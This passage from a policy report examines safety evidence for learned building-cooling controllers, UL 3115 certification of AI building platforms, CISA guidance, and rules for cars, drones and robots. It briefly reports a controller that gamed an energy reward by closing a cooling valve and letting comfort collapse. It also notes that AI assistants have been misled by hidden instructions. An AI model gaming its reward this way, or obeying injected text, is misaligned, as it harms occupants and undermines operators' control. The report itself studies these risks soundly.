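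The hotel system also limits each valve's movement to 10 percentage points every five minutes, whatever the network calculates. Closing a fully open valve therefore takes at least 50 minutes. This gives staff time to notice a mistake, but it also slows urgent changes.

### One decision, step by step

Take an invented plant with the same limit of 45°F on its supply water, which is now at 43.5°F. The software compares four set points for the chiller, with everything else unchanged:

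| Set point | Predicted power | Warmest supply water in 15 minutes | Standard deviation | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47°F | 410 kW | 45.6°F | 0.3°F | 45.9°F | Discarded |
| 46°F | 425 kW | 44.8°F | 0.5°F | 45.3°F | Discarded |
| 45°F | 440 kW | 44.4°F | 0.2°F | 44.6°F | Chosen |
| 44°F | 460 kW | 43.9°F | 0.2°F | 44.1°F | Allowed, but uses more power |

The action that uses the least power, 47°F, would probably break the limit. The action that uses the next least would probably stay within it, but the networks' predictions for it differ too much. The software therefore sends 45°F to the plant, which draws 30 kilowatts more than 47°F would, or 2.5 kilowatt-hours over five minutes.

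The local controller then checks that 45°F is between 40 and 52°F. It would also have accepted 47°F, because it doesn't predict how warm the supply water will become. If a fault in the cloud had skipped the filter, the plant would have relied on the automatic return to ordinary rules once the water became too warm.

### Why testing differs from testing a car

Learned control of a cooling plant is slower to test than a car's emergency braking. Testers can see within seconds whether a car brakes for a dummy on a test track, and they can repeat the trial many times a day. BCOOLER collected only about 300 readings a day, most of them similar to the ones just before. Some choices also take much longer to assess. A chiller that stops must stay off for up to two hours, but BCOOLER's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers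 to run.

Small savings take especially long to confirm. Ali and colleagues calculate that, even at only 68% confidence, their hotel trial would need about four weeks to measure a 10% saving to within half its size, and about four months for a 5% saving. Meanwhile, the plant changes as dirt builds up in the chillers until someone cleans them and sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. Luo and colleagues couldn't work out which of their improvements had helped, because comparing versions would have taken too long.

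Experiments on a live site can also be risky. Meta (2022) warns that a single miscalculation could cause a data centre to lose power. Zhan and colleagues built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit to compare methods without endangering customers' equipment.

A successful trial in one building may prove little about another. Buildings differ in layout, equipment and climate, whereas cars of the same model are nearly identical, so each one adds to the evidence about the rest. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to find controllers that transfer better between buildings. Contestants train their controllers on six simulated buildings, and the organisers score them on six others in different climates. None of the organisers' four hand-written controllers is best everywhere. Trials at four real sites are due to follow.

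Simulators have the same problem. Goldfeder and Sipple (2023), in *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control*, adjusted one to match a two-storey building with 127 devices. After six simulated hours, it was just over half a degree off. That may be accurate enough for training, but engineers would have to calibrate it again for the next building. Zhan and colleagues consider the gap between simulators and real server rooms too large, and train on operating records instead. Such records contain only what past controllers did. Meta prefers a simulator because it can include conditions that have never occurred at the site, but a simulator can be wrong in unusual conditions, which is where engineers need it most.

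Developers can reduce the risk by testing in stages. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, proposes starting in a simulator, then checking on hardware, then running the new controller in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but its decisions are only logged. The controller would then run a few non-critical units under supervision. Shadow mode can reveal absurd commands and software faults, but it can't show how the building would respond to the new controller, because the old one still determines every temperature the new one receives. Ali and colleagues therefore conclude that shadow mode can show whether a controller is fit to take over, but not whether it would do better.

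A system also has to run for a long time without a violation to show that violations are rare. By the 3/p rule, Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours without a violation show with 95% confidence only that violations happen less than once every 667 hours, or about once a month. This bound assumes that the hours were independent and typical of the whole year.

### How much time people have to react

Staff have less time to step in when a room produces more heat. Khabbazi and Kircher model a room of 25 square metres that takes 0.27 kilowatt-hours to warm by 1°C. If cooling stops while people, sunlight and computers add half a kilowatt, the room warms by about 2°C an hour, ignoring heat lost through the walls. Someone will probably complain long before anyone is in danger. With 20 kilowatts of servers in the same room, the temperature rises by 1.2°C a minute, from 25°C to 35°C in about eight minutes.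 Software that acts every five minutes would make only one or two decisions in that time.

Stale air builds up slowly and is easier to miss. Two office workers in that room each breathe out about 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide a second. If the controller cuts their fresh air from 10 litres a second each to 3, the concentration eventually rises from about 900 parts per million to about 2,100. Most of the rise takes three and a half hours, and a thermostat doesn't detect it. A building needs carbon dioxide sensors, or a minimum airflow that the software can't reduce.

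Without such a minimum, a controller can save energy by making conditions worse for occupants. Ali and colleagues found that if they rewarded their controller for using less energy than its target, the best strategy was to close the cooling valve and let comfort fall sharply, so they removed that reward. The score in Goldfeder and colleagues' competition covers temperature, energy and carbon emissions but not fresh air, so their simulator keeps every damper at least 10% open.

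### Documented harm and possible harm

Poor air has already occurred in a real trial, when the US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, tested energy-saving software in a Las Vegas courthouse. GSA's *GEB Software with Supervisory Control* (2026) reports that the software saved 4.3% of the building's energy. But early in the trial, the pressure in the air ducts was too low, which reduced airflow and made rooms muggy. Occupants complained, and staff had to override the software. They fixed the pressure, but complaints about hot and cold rooms increased, and the operators eventually asked for the software to be disabled.

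As in the Oregon drone crashes, machine learning may not have caused the problem. The software used it to predict peaks in electricity demand, but a fixed sequence of steps lowered the duct pressure. GSA recommends keeping a person involved and testing across seasons, which could take a year.

Learned control may also wear equipment out faster. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a study of an Australian university, a learned controller ran the chillers more efficiently than fixed rules did. But it let their load fall below the lower limit more often, for short periods when the campus needed little cooling.

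None of these sources reports an injury or destroyed equipment. Overheated servers would probably slow down or switch off before they were damaged, but a hospital or emergency service might depend on those servers. A hospital that itself lost cooling might have to postpone operations, move patients or throw away medicines. Medical users can share a cooling plant with shops and restaurants, as the clinic in Luo and colleagues' second building did.

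Disabled smoke control could be the deadliest failure. In some buildings, the same fans and dampers supply fresh air on normal days and clear smoke during a fire. If the learned controller kept a damper closed to save energy, smoke could fill an escape route within minutes. Returning to the ordinary cooling rules wouldn't help, because they aren't designed for a fire either. The fire alarm system needs its own connection to the fans and dampers, with priority over both the learned controller and the ordinary one. The owner can test this, whether or not the platform is certified (under UL 3115, for instance), by triggering the alarm while the learned controller is running at its most energy-saving settings, and again with its network connection cut.

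## Certifying an AI building platform under UL 3115

An owner who can't run such tests may look for a safety certificate instead. On October 31, 2025, UL Solutions (UL), an American company that has put its mark on products for more than 120 years, published UL 3115, a set of safety criteria for AI-based products. UL 3115 is an Outline of Investigation, which UL Solutions (2025) describes as criteria for technologies that have no established UL standard.

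UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates on March 12, 2026. One covers Omniconn Platform 4.0, a United Arab Emirates company's software for buildings. The other covers one AI component of Qcells' energy management system for data centres. Qcells is a clean-energy company owned by the South Korean group Hanwha.

### One recommendation, from sensor to operator

Omniconn's platform connects a building's cooling, sensors, energy meters and fire panels to one dashboard. UL Solutions' *Advancing Trust in AI-Enabled Smart Building Operations* describes how the platform handles a hot morning in an office building. The outdoor temperature rises earlier than forecast, and the sunny side of the building warms faster than usual. The platform compares live readings with past patterns, flags the difference and recommends a change, such as more cooling in certain zones.

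In a hypothetical example, the sensor in an east-facing zone reads 25.5°C at ten in the morning, when 23.5°C is normal. The platform recommends cooling the air supplied to that zone from 15°C to 13°C. The dashboard shows that the zone is 2°C above its usual temperature and that the weather is 3°C hotter than forecast. The operator can approve, modify or decline the change, and later checks whether the temperature has settled.

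Qcells' component works in a similar way. It uses weather forecasts, electricity prices and the data centre's expected demand to plan the site's energy use. An operator has to approve each plan before any equipment acts on it, and the system logs its reasons and the outcome, according to UL Solutions' *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells’ Data Center Energy Management System Control Component*.

Omniconn's platform may sometimes act without an operator's approval. UL's account describes operators as in control throughout, but it also lists "initiating automated operating procedures" among the platform's roles, without explaining whether anyone has to approve these procedures first. Approval hardly matters if a procedure only sends a technician to look at a pump, but a buyer needs to know whether it is required before the platform can stop a fan or silence a signal from a fire panel.

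### What UL assesses

UL Solutions groups the criteria into technical, ethical and governance topics, which include fairness and data privacy as well as reliability. For a building platform, six topics bear most directly on safety. Documents can supply part of the evidence for each, but the rest has to come from a running system:

| Topic | What documents can show | What takes a running system |
|---|---|---|
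| Reliability | The developer's risk assessment and test results | How often the advice is wrong, for instance after a sensor fails |
| Explanations for operators | What the dashboard displays and which limitations the developer has disclosed | Whether operators notice a wrong recommendation |
| Human override | Who can approve, change or stop an action | Whether the equipment obeys, and how quickly |
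| Accountability | Who is responsible for each risk, and what the system logs | Whether an investigator can reconstruct a decision from the log |
| Cybersecurity | Network design and access rules | Whether a hired attacker can get in |
| Changes over the product's life | Procedures for updates, monitoring and returning to an earlier version | Whether the earlier version works after a failed update |

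Document review suits accountability best, because assigning responsibility is largely a matter of writing it down. It is weakest for reliability. If the platform makes 40 recommendations a day, showing that fewer than one in 1,000 is harmful would take 75 days, because the 3/p rule requires 3,000 recommendations without a harmful one. Somebody would also have to check each recommendation. UL's accounts of the two cases don't include the number of trials or an error rate.

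### Document review or testing?

Robert Slone, UL's chief scientist, said in a May 2026 interview (UL Solutions, *Building Trust in AI*) that UL provided these services "entirely through document review" and did no physical testing. Customers send UL documents showing how they built their AI. But Slone also said in the interview that UL tests how a system responds under different conditions.

UL says its assessment of Omniconn included a review of documents, an evaluation of processes and "targeted technical examination", but it doesn't describe what the examination involved. UL gives more detail about the Qcells assessment. UL staff watched demonstrations, including some of how the component behaves when something fails, and Qcells ran its own tests. UL also mentions stress testing. Hanwha's *Qcells achieves an industry-first safety benchmark for AI energy management* (2026) adds that UL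 evaluated the system in simulated data-centre scenarios.

These statements conflict less than they seem to if Slone used "document review" loosely. A customer's test report is a document, and watching software respond to a simulated fault involves no physical testing. UL Solutions' *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026) allows the material a customer provides to include code review and demonstrations. UL may also have examined the first two products more closely than its usual service requires.

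None of these accounts describes UL running the software in a real building and measuring what the equipment did. The Omniconn certificate is therefore evidence that UL found documented safeguards and examined some of the technology behind them. The evidence for Qcells is somewhat stronger because UL saw the component respond to faults, although Qcells itself ran at least some of the tests. Neither certificate shows how often the product gives bad advice, and Omniconn's doesn't show what its platform would do to the fans in a fire.

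Jason Chan of UL said in July 2026 that UL 3115 is designed to evaluate how AI systems behave in real operating conditions (UL Solutions, *What It Takes to Build Trustworthy AI in a Rapidly Changing World*, 2026). The aim is sensible, but documents alone can't achieve it.

Slone stresses that the certificate applies to one version and one use at a particular time, and that UL relies on monitoring and recertification to keep up with changes. If Omniconn retrains its models and releases version 4.1, the evidence for 4.0 may no longer apply. The evidence may also not apply if a hospital installs a platform that UL assessed for offices. An owner should check that the certificate matches the installed version and how the building uses it.

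### The case for the scheme

UL mainly argues that companies are already selling AI products and governments have set few rules for them. In *UL Solutions rolls out a new standard to fill a gap* (Brady, 2026), UL's chief executive, Jennifer Scanlon, says customers want a standard whether or not regulation exists. UL Solutions' *Decoder Podcast* (2026) cites the lack of agreed international frameworks for AI safety. UL can also revise an Outline of Investigation faster than a full standard, which matters when the products change every few months.

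UL 3115 applies to individual products. Two better-known documents, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, mostly cover how an organisation manages AI. A company with excellent policies can still sell a bad controller, so it is useful to check the product itself.

The certification process seems to have changed how Omniconn works. Its teams had to write down who makes decisions about AI risks and how operators learn about the software's limitations. This account comes from UL's promotional case study, but it is plausible because engineers often find gaps in a design when they have to explain it to an outsider.

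Slone also argues that electricity, aviation and biotechnology spread widely only after credible oversight won public confidence. Aviation is an argument for stronger oversight than UL can offer, because governments can ground an aircraft. UL can withdraw its mark, but it can't order a building owner to switch off a platform.

### What buyers may read into a familiar mark

UL's mark goes on about 22 billion products a year, including toaster cords and tree lights, and Brady sums up its meaning as "This won't kill you". Testers can check this for a toaster by running it until it overheats. A buyer who sees the mark on building software may assume that UL tested the software in a similar way.

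This confusion could do the most damage in fire safety. UL has long certified fire alarm control panels under a separate standard, UL 864, and a UL 3115 certificate for a platform that connects to such panels could look like part of the same approval. UL Solutions specifies that its AI service certifies only AI safety and doesn't certify a larger product that contains the assessed one. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* displays a "UL AI Mark", which at least shows that the certification concerns AI. A short public report on what UL examined and what it left out would help more.

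Companies pay UL to certify their products. This is normal in product certification, and manufacturers pay notified bodies too, but EU law sets the requirements that a notified body checks. Under UL's contract terms, UL alone identifies the requirements. UL also sells training and advice on AI safety. For some medical devices, it refuses to sell consultancy to the customers it certifies. Its overview of AI services doesn't cover whether one client can buy both advice and certification.

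Assessors can be biased when the client pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors' reports were much more accurate, and the factories polluted less.

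UL has more reason to be careful than a small local auditor, because a scandal over one AI certificate could reduce the value of its mark on everything else. But outsiders can't tell how careful it was without seeing the evidence. Random rechecks by another laboratory would be a practical remedy because they don't require changing who pays for certification.

### Why operators approve bad advice

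Both products rely on an operator to catch mistakes, and experiments suggest that people often don't. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was usually right and instruments that the students knew were always right. When the aid's advice contradicted the instruments, the students followed the advice about 65% of the time.

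Experts are misled less often by wrong AI suggestions, but they still make many mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

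Neither experiment involved a cooling plant, and an operator who has run the same building for ten years may spot errors that a student would miss. But the operator probably has other work, and checking 40 recommendations a day for five minutes each would take three hours and 20 minutes. If one recommendation in 100 is bad and the operator approves 65% of the bad ones, a bad action goes ahead about every four days, compared with every two and a half days without an approval step. Approval would therefore stop about a third of bad actions, far less than a buyer might expect from the phrase "human in control".

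An operator who approves 99% of recommendations may have excellent software or may have stopped reading them. The owner can find out which by planting wrong recommendations in a training version of the dashboard. If an operator catches 20 out of 30, the true catch rate is probably between about 50% and 80%. Even the top of that range is too low for approval to be the only protection, so automatic limits on the equipment have to stop the errors the operator misses.

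Approval also doesn't help when the software fails to flag a problem. In the flight experiment, students without the aid noticed about 97% of the events they were supposed to catch, while students with the aid noticed only about 59% of the events it failed to flag. A building operator who relies on the dashboard could similarly miss a fault even though the fire panel displays it.

### What an explanation must contain

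An AI system's explanations can make people more or less likely to accept its wrong answers. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it was right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people caught more of its errors when the explanation made the answer much easier to check.

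Suppose a cleaner has left a blind open in the east-facing zone and the sun is shining on the temperature sensor. The room is really at 23.5°C. The dashboard accurately explains why the software proposed more cooling, and the hot weather makes the explanation convincing, so the operator approves cooling the room doesn't need.

To catch this error, the operator needs evidence that doesn't come from the same sensor. A second sensor in the duct that carries air out of the zone would still read about 23.5°C. If the dashboard showed both readings side by side, the operator could see the conflict in seconds. The explanation should include a prediction, such as "this zone will cool by 2°C within 30 minutes", so that the operator can notice afterwards if something was wrong. It should also warn when conditions differ from those in the training data, since the software's advice is least reliable then.

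UL assessed whether Omniconn's outputs are "transparent, explainable", but it doesn't report testing whether explanations help operators catch more errors. Such a test would take few resources. Half of the operators could see recommendations with explanations and half without, and the testers would count how many planted errors each group approved.

### The CISA guidance

On December 3, 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published guidance on the same problems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management and fire control systems. The guidance is for owners of critical infrastructure, but an ordinary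 office building with similar controls has many of the same problems.

According to CISA guidance, AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions, because it may not be reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information. CISA also recommends limiting how far AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Owners should therefore set thresholds at which a system returns to ordinary automation or manual control.

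The agencies are more cautious than UL's certificates suggest. They don't consider human oversight enough on its own, and warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run a plant without it. They recommend training people to check the AI's output with other sensors or their own senses. They also advise owners to ask for clear explanations, but consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for industrial settings.

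False alarms make oversight harder. CISA tells owners to compare the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose software checks a plant 1,000 times and a real fault exists during only one check. If the software wrongly raises an alarm in 2% of the other checks, the operator gets about 20 false alarms for one real fault. After a few weeks, many people would stop investigating the alarms.

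The guidance calls for testing as well as document review. Owners should first test an AI system on equipment set aside for the purpose, then on a more realistic setup with real hardware, and only then in live use. An owner who buys a certified platform still has to run these tests, because the certificate covers the product and not the building's own wiring, dampers and fire panels.

The agencies also warn that connecting AI to control systems gives attackers new ways in, including instructions hidden in the material a model processes. AI assistants connected to household devices have already been misled by text they processed. The agencies prefer designs in which the control network sends data to the AI system but gives it no permanent route back. This suits a platform that only advises, but one that sends commands to cooling and fire equipment needs a route back, and the owner has to restrict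 which commands can use it.

The guidance is voluntary, but owners can write parts of it into their contracts. CISA suggests requiring vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and letting the operator switch off the AI features. It also recommends logging the AI's decisions under a separate identity from those used by people and other machines. If a damper closes at the wrong moment, an investigator can then tell whether the software or a person closed it.

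## Testing, explanation and control requirements compared

A building owner can install AI software that no authority has approved, while a delivery company needs government permission to fly its drones out of sight. The table compares the requirements for typical products.

| | Main evidence of safety | Who needs an explanation | Safe state | Time to intervene | Who approves it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
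| Cars | Crash rates over many miles; safety case; simulation and track tests | Investigators and regulators, after a crash | Stopped out of traffic | About a second | US: the maker certifies its own car, and some states issue permits. EU: an authority, before sale |
| Drones | Assessment of the design and the operation; test flights; proofs for small networks | The aviation authority, before flight; the remote operator, during it | On clear ground, after a controlled landing | A few seconds | The aviation authority, before flight |
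| Robots | Hazard analysis; reliability of the stop function; trials of each task | The assessor, before sale; people nearby, during use | Standing still, or crouching for a humanoid | One or two seconds | EU: the maker, or a notified body for some riskier types, before sale. US: usually nobody |
| Building systems | Trials in the building itself; limits on settings | The operator, before approving a change | Ordinary controls, with fire protection working | Minutes to hours | Usually nobody; some makers buy a voluntary certificate such as UL 3115 |

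### Why the requirements differ

How fast a system acts determines whether a person can serve as a safeguard. A building operator has time to read why the software recommends colder water, but nobody can review a steering command before the car carries it out. Explanations of a car's behaviour are therefore mainly for regulators and investigators.

The people at risk also differ. Unlike a taxi company, which can't train a city's pedestrians, a port can train its workers and fence off lanes, so machinery law can rely partly on instructions and barriers.

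Roads follow common rules and use similar signs, so a car's crash record in one city is some evidence of how safe it will be in another. Buildings vary too much for test results to carry over in this way, so their owners depend more on trials in the building itself.

The amount of operating data varies even more. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, or about 270,000 hours at an average of 15 miles an hour. Amazon's drones make nearly 6,000 deliveries a day, or about 7,000 hours of flight a week at ten minutes each. Fernride's three tractors in Estonia could run for at most 504 hours a week, and nobody publishes the hours that humanoids work near people. Crash statistics can therefore provide much of the evidence that a large taxi fleet is safe, while the other products depend mainly on evidence about their design.

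Some differences have historical causes. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced federal certificates for American aircraft and pilots when commercial aviation was still small, and the industry had asked for such a law to win public trust. When Congress set up federal car-safety regulation in 1966, Americans already owned tens of millions of cars, and the law left manufacturers to certify their own cars. EU machinery law dates from 1989 and was meant to let machines cross borders without a new approval in each country. Fire insurers backed UL's founding in 1894, and private certification still plays a large part in building safety.

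### Self-certification and approval before flight

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover parts such as brakes, lamps and seat belts. NHTSA doesn't approve a model before sale, but it can test cars on the market, investigate defects and order recalls. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule covered automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

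NHTSA is updating its guidance, which would remain voluntary. The comment period runs until July 31, 2027. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects documents on vehicle regulation, lists possible chapters on work zones, behaviour after a crash and safety cases. Waymo's freeway entries would fall under work zones, and the Cruise dragging under behaviour after a crash.

Aviation authorities normally approve an aircraft's design and the company that flies it before commercial flights begin. For drones, they also assess the operation. The proposed American drone rule, Part 108, would let manufacturers declare compliance themselves, which would bring drone regulation closer to the American model for cars. The United Nations regulation brings the rules for driverless cars closer to the aviation model.

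### The United Nations regulation on automated driving

The UN forum voted on the same technical rules twice on June 24, 2026, because two treaties govern vehicle standards. Under a 1958 agreement, whose parties include the EU and Japan, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to a 1998 agreement, which lacks this mutual recognition (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

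The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30, 2026. It will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. That many objections seem unlikely because everyone who voted in June was in favour.

The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each party is expected to start that process but can notify the forum that it has decided not to adopt the regulation. The United States could adopt the text and keep self-certification because, according to AUTOCRYPT, the regulation allows either system. A company would then certify that it has a valid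 safety case, and NHTSA might examine it only after something had gone wrong.

Both versions cover systems that do all of the driving within stated operating conditions, including those that sometimes ask a person to take over. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer argues this in a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and road tests. An authority or assessor reviews the case and audits the company's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding hazards, releasing software and handling incidents. Such an audit of Cruise might have found that a paralegal was preparing crash reports with little supervision.

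Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on these documents and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs. This approach suits open roads, where no fixed set of tests could cover every situation. But the result depends on which situations the manufacturer and the auditor think of, and a safety case for the Cruise car would probably have left out a crash like the one in 2023.

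The human standard is also open to interpretation. Under a proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they define a competent and careful driver, and no method would be presumed better than another. Waymo's record is based on a comparison with average drivers. If a careful driver had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, a ratio nobody has measured, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 64%, which would still be a large advantage.

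Governments are already discussing amendments. In October 2026 Japan raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Such a model may lack the separate steps that let investigators of the Cruise crash compare where the software had placed the pedestrian with the rule it then applied. The United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in the text have no matching assessment, and vice versa. It also listed open questions about the "mitigated risk condition", including what a car must do after reaching it.

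The rules can be more specific where the operating conditions are narrow, as in a car park, because testers can list the situations to check, which they could not do for a whole city. Since 2022 the EU has let manufacturers register up to 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards removing that limit for cars that park themselves. Such a car may drive at no more than 30 kilometres an hour and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its path. Testers place the smallest person it has to detect behind a curve, at the top of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space, and the authority sets the pass mark.

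### Approval before use or correction afterwards

Approval before use can prevent the first injury, but only if someone can find the fault in advance. Suppose a fault in a taxi's software injures one person every 10 million miles. By the 3/p rule, showing that injuries are rarer than this would take 30 million miles without an injury. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 500 days to cover that distance. With this fault, Waymo's fleet would injure someone after about two and a half weeks on average, and engineers could then look for the cause.

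Correcting products after release therefore finds rare faults much faster, but people can get hurt before a fault is found. It also works only if the company reports the incident honestly and its fix works. Cruise left out of its reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after a recall.

Other faults can be found without millions of miles of testing. A hazard analysis might have revealed that Amazon's drones could switch off their motors in mid-air, and a reviewer with the power to refuse approval gives a company a strong reason to do that analysis well. Approval is the better tool for these faults, while correction is better for strange combinations of circumstances that nobody foresaw.

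The United Nations regulation combines approval with later monitoring and reporting. As written, it is the more demanding model, but no fleet has a track record under it yet.

### How the EU AI Act treats the four

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI in every sector. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the systems are accurate and resist attacks.

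A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. For products, the Act lists existing EU laws in two sections. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts and medical devices, and the Act's duties apply directly to high-risk AI in those products. Section B includes the laws on road vehicles and aviation, and for those products the Act leaves almost everything to the sector's own rules.

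In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved machinery from Section A to Section B and postponed the high-risk duties:

| | Position under the AI Act | Where the requirements come from | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Section B | Vehicle approval law, as the EU updates it | None fixed |
| Drones | Section B | Aviation law, as the EU updates it | None fixed |
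| Robots and port tractors | Section B since July 2026 | Machinery Regulation, with new AI requirements | By August 2, 2028 |
| Building systems | High-risk if they are safety components of listed infrastructure | The AI Act itself | December 2, 2027 |

The new date for high-risk AI in Section A products is also August 2, 2028, a year later than before. The date for the listed uses moved back 16 months, to December 2, 2027. The EU postponed both because technical standards were late and member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time.

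For cars and drones, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) predicts that these rules will gradually absorb the requirements. But the duty to take them into account is weak and has no deadline, and vehicle or aviation experts could decide that a requirement doesn't suit their machines. The amendment also lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products if they first set up a framework with safeguards.

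The instruction for machinery is stronger. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's rules on risk management, data, human oversight, monitoring and incident reports, and give a consistent level of protection. The change spares manufacturers from complying with two overlapping laws, a problem that Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act.

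The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, but its AI requirements may not apply until August 2028, a gap of up to 18 months. In the meantime, a driverless tractor has to meet the Regulation's existing rules, such as those on self-evolving systems.

The new requirements may also miss many machines. They cover only high-risk systems, and AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. Lawyers disagree about whether a machine needs that assessment if its network is frozen after training, because they dispute whether such a network is "self-evolving". The Omnibus makes this question more important but doesn't settle it. If no assessment is needed, a tractor that relies on a frozen network to stop for people could avoid both the notified body and the new AI requirements.

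The Act has no separate section for buildings. It lists as high-risk any AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The same system in an ordinary office block would apparently not be high-risk under this heading, because office blocks aren't on the list, even though a fire in either building could kill people.

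Cooling software is harder to classify. The Omnibus excludes AI that only optimises performance or saves effort, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that saves energy in an office would normally be excluded. The provider of a controller for a data centre that runs an emergency call service would have to consider what happens if the servers overheat. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission interprets the infrastructure category narrowly in its draft guidelines. Providers also define the intended purpose of their products, which gives them a reason to advertise savings rather than safety.

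A provider that sells the first unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A building platform launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, but its provider would have to decide whether each retrained model counts as a significant change.

### One general standard or separate rules for each sector

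The argument for a general standard is that learned components fail in similar ways in very different machines. For example, a wrong sensor reading can cause errors in a drone, a car or a cooling plant, and an update can change every copy at once. The Omnibus lists unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness, attacks and lack of transparency as risks that come from AI itself, and says the Act complements product laws without duplicating them. An inspector who has learned to ask about these risks in one sector can ask about them in another, which could help a small authority that may not have its own AI experts. A general standard also covers new products before anyone has written a rule for them.

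The argument for sector rules is that different machines need different safety measures. Cutting the power makes a warehouse cart safe, but not a drone in flight. Human oversight also has to differ, because an operator can approve a data centre's energy plan but a passenger can't approve each turn of a car's steering wheel. A standard general enough to cover all these products would give engineers little to test. An AI standard would also miss failures outside the learned component, such as the fault in the landing logic that probably caused Amazon's Oregon crashes. Aviation and machinery regulators already examine the whole product.

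The Netherlands proposed a compromise for vehicles in October 2026. Companies would run an "AI management system" covering data, training, testing and changes, alongside their existing systems for safety and cybersecurity. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid AI tests for each product and new approvals for each model update. The same procedures could work for drones or robots. But good procedures don't prove that a particular update is safe, so some updates should still need approval. An update that affects when a car stops or moves after a crash should still need a test.

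### A delivery robot on the pavement

A hypothetical delivery robot shows what each approach would miss. It weighs 35 kilograms, drives at walking speed, recognises people with a frozen neural network and calls a remote worker when it gets stuck. It spends most of each trip among pedestrians but also has to cross roads.

Vehicle rules don't cover the delivery robot. EU approval law applies to motor vehicles designed to go faster than 25 kilometres an hour, and UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and two classes of light vehicle. In the EU, the robot is therefore probably a machine, like a port tractor. In the United States, federal law defines a motor vehicle as one made primarily for public streets, roads and highways, so state and city rules matter more. Virginia's 2017 law allowed robots of up to 50 pounds at 10 miles an hour, while Pennsylvania's 2020 law allowed 550 pounds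 at 12 miles an hour in pedestrian areas. At those limits, an empty Pennsylvania robot would hit a person with about 16 times as much energy as a Virginia one.

Machinery rules would require the manufacturer to calculate stopping distances and show that the robot detects people. These rules suit a yard with trained staff better than a pavement with toddlers, guide dogs and wheelchairs, and they wouldn't cover when the robot should cross a road. Vehicle rules cover crossings and traffic law, but many of their requirements, such as seat belts, make no sense for the robot.

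Standing still can also be dangerous, even though it counts as the safe state for a robot in a warehouse. In *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, describes crossing a busy street and finding a delivery robot parked on the kerb ramp she needed to get off the road.

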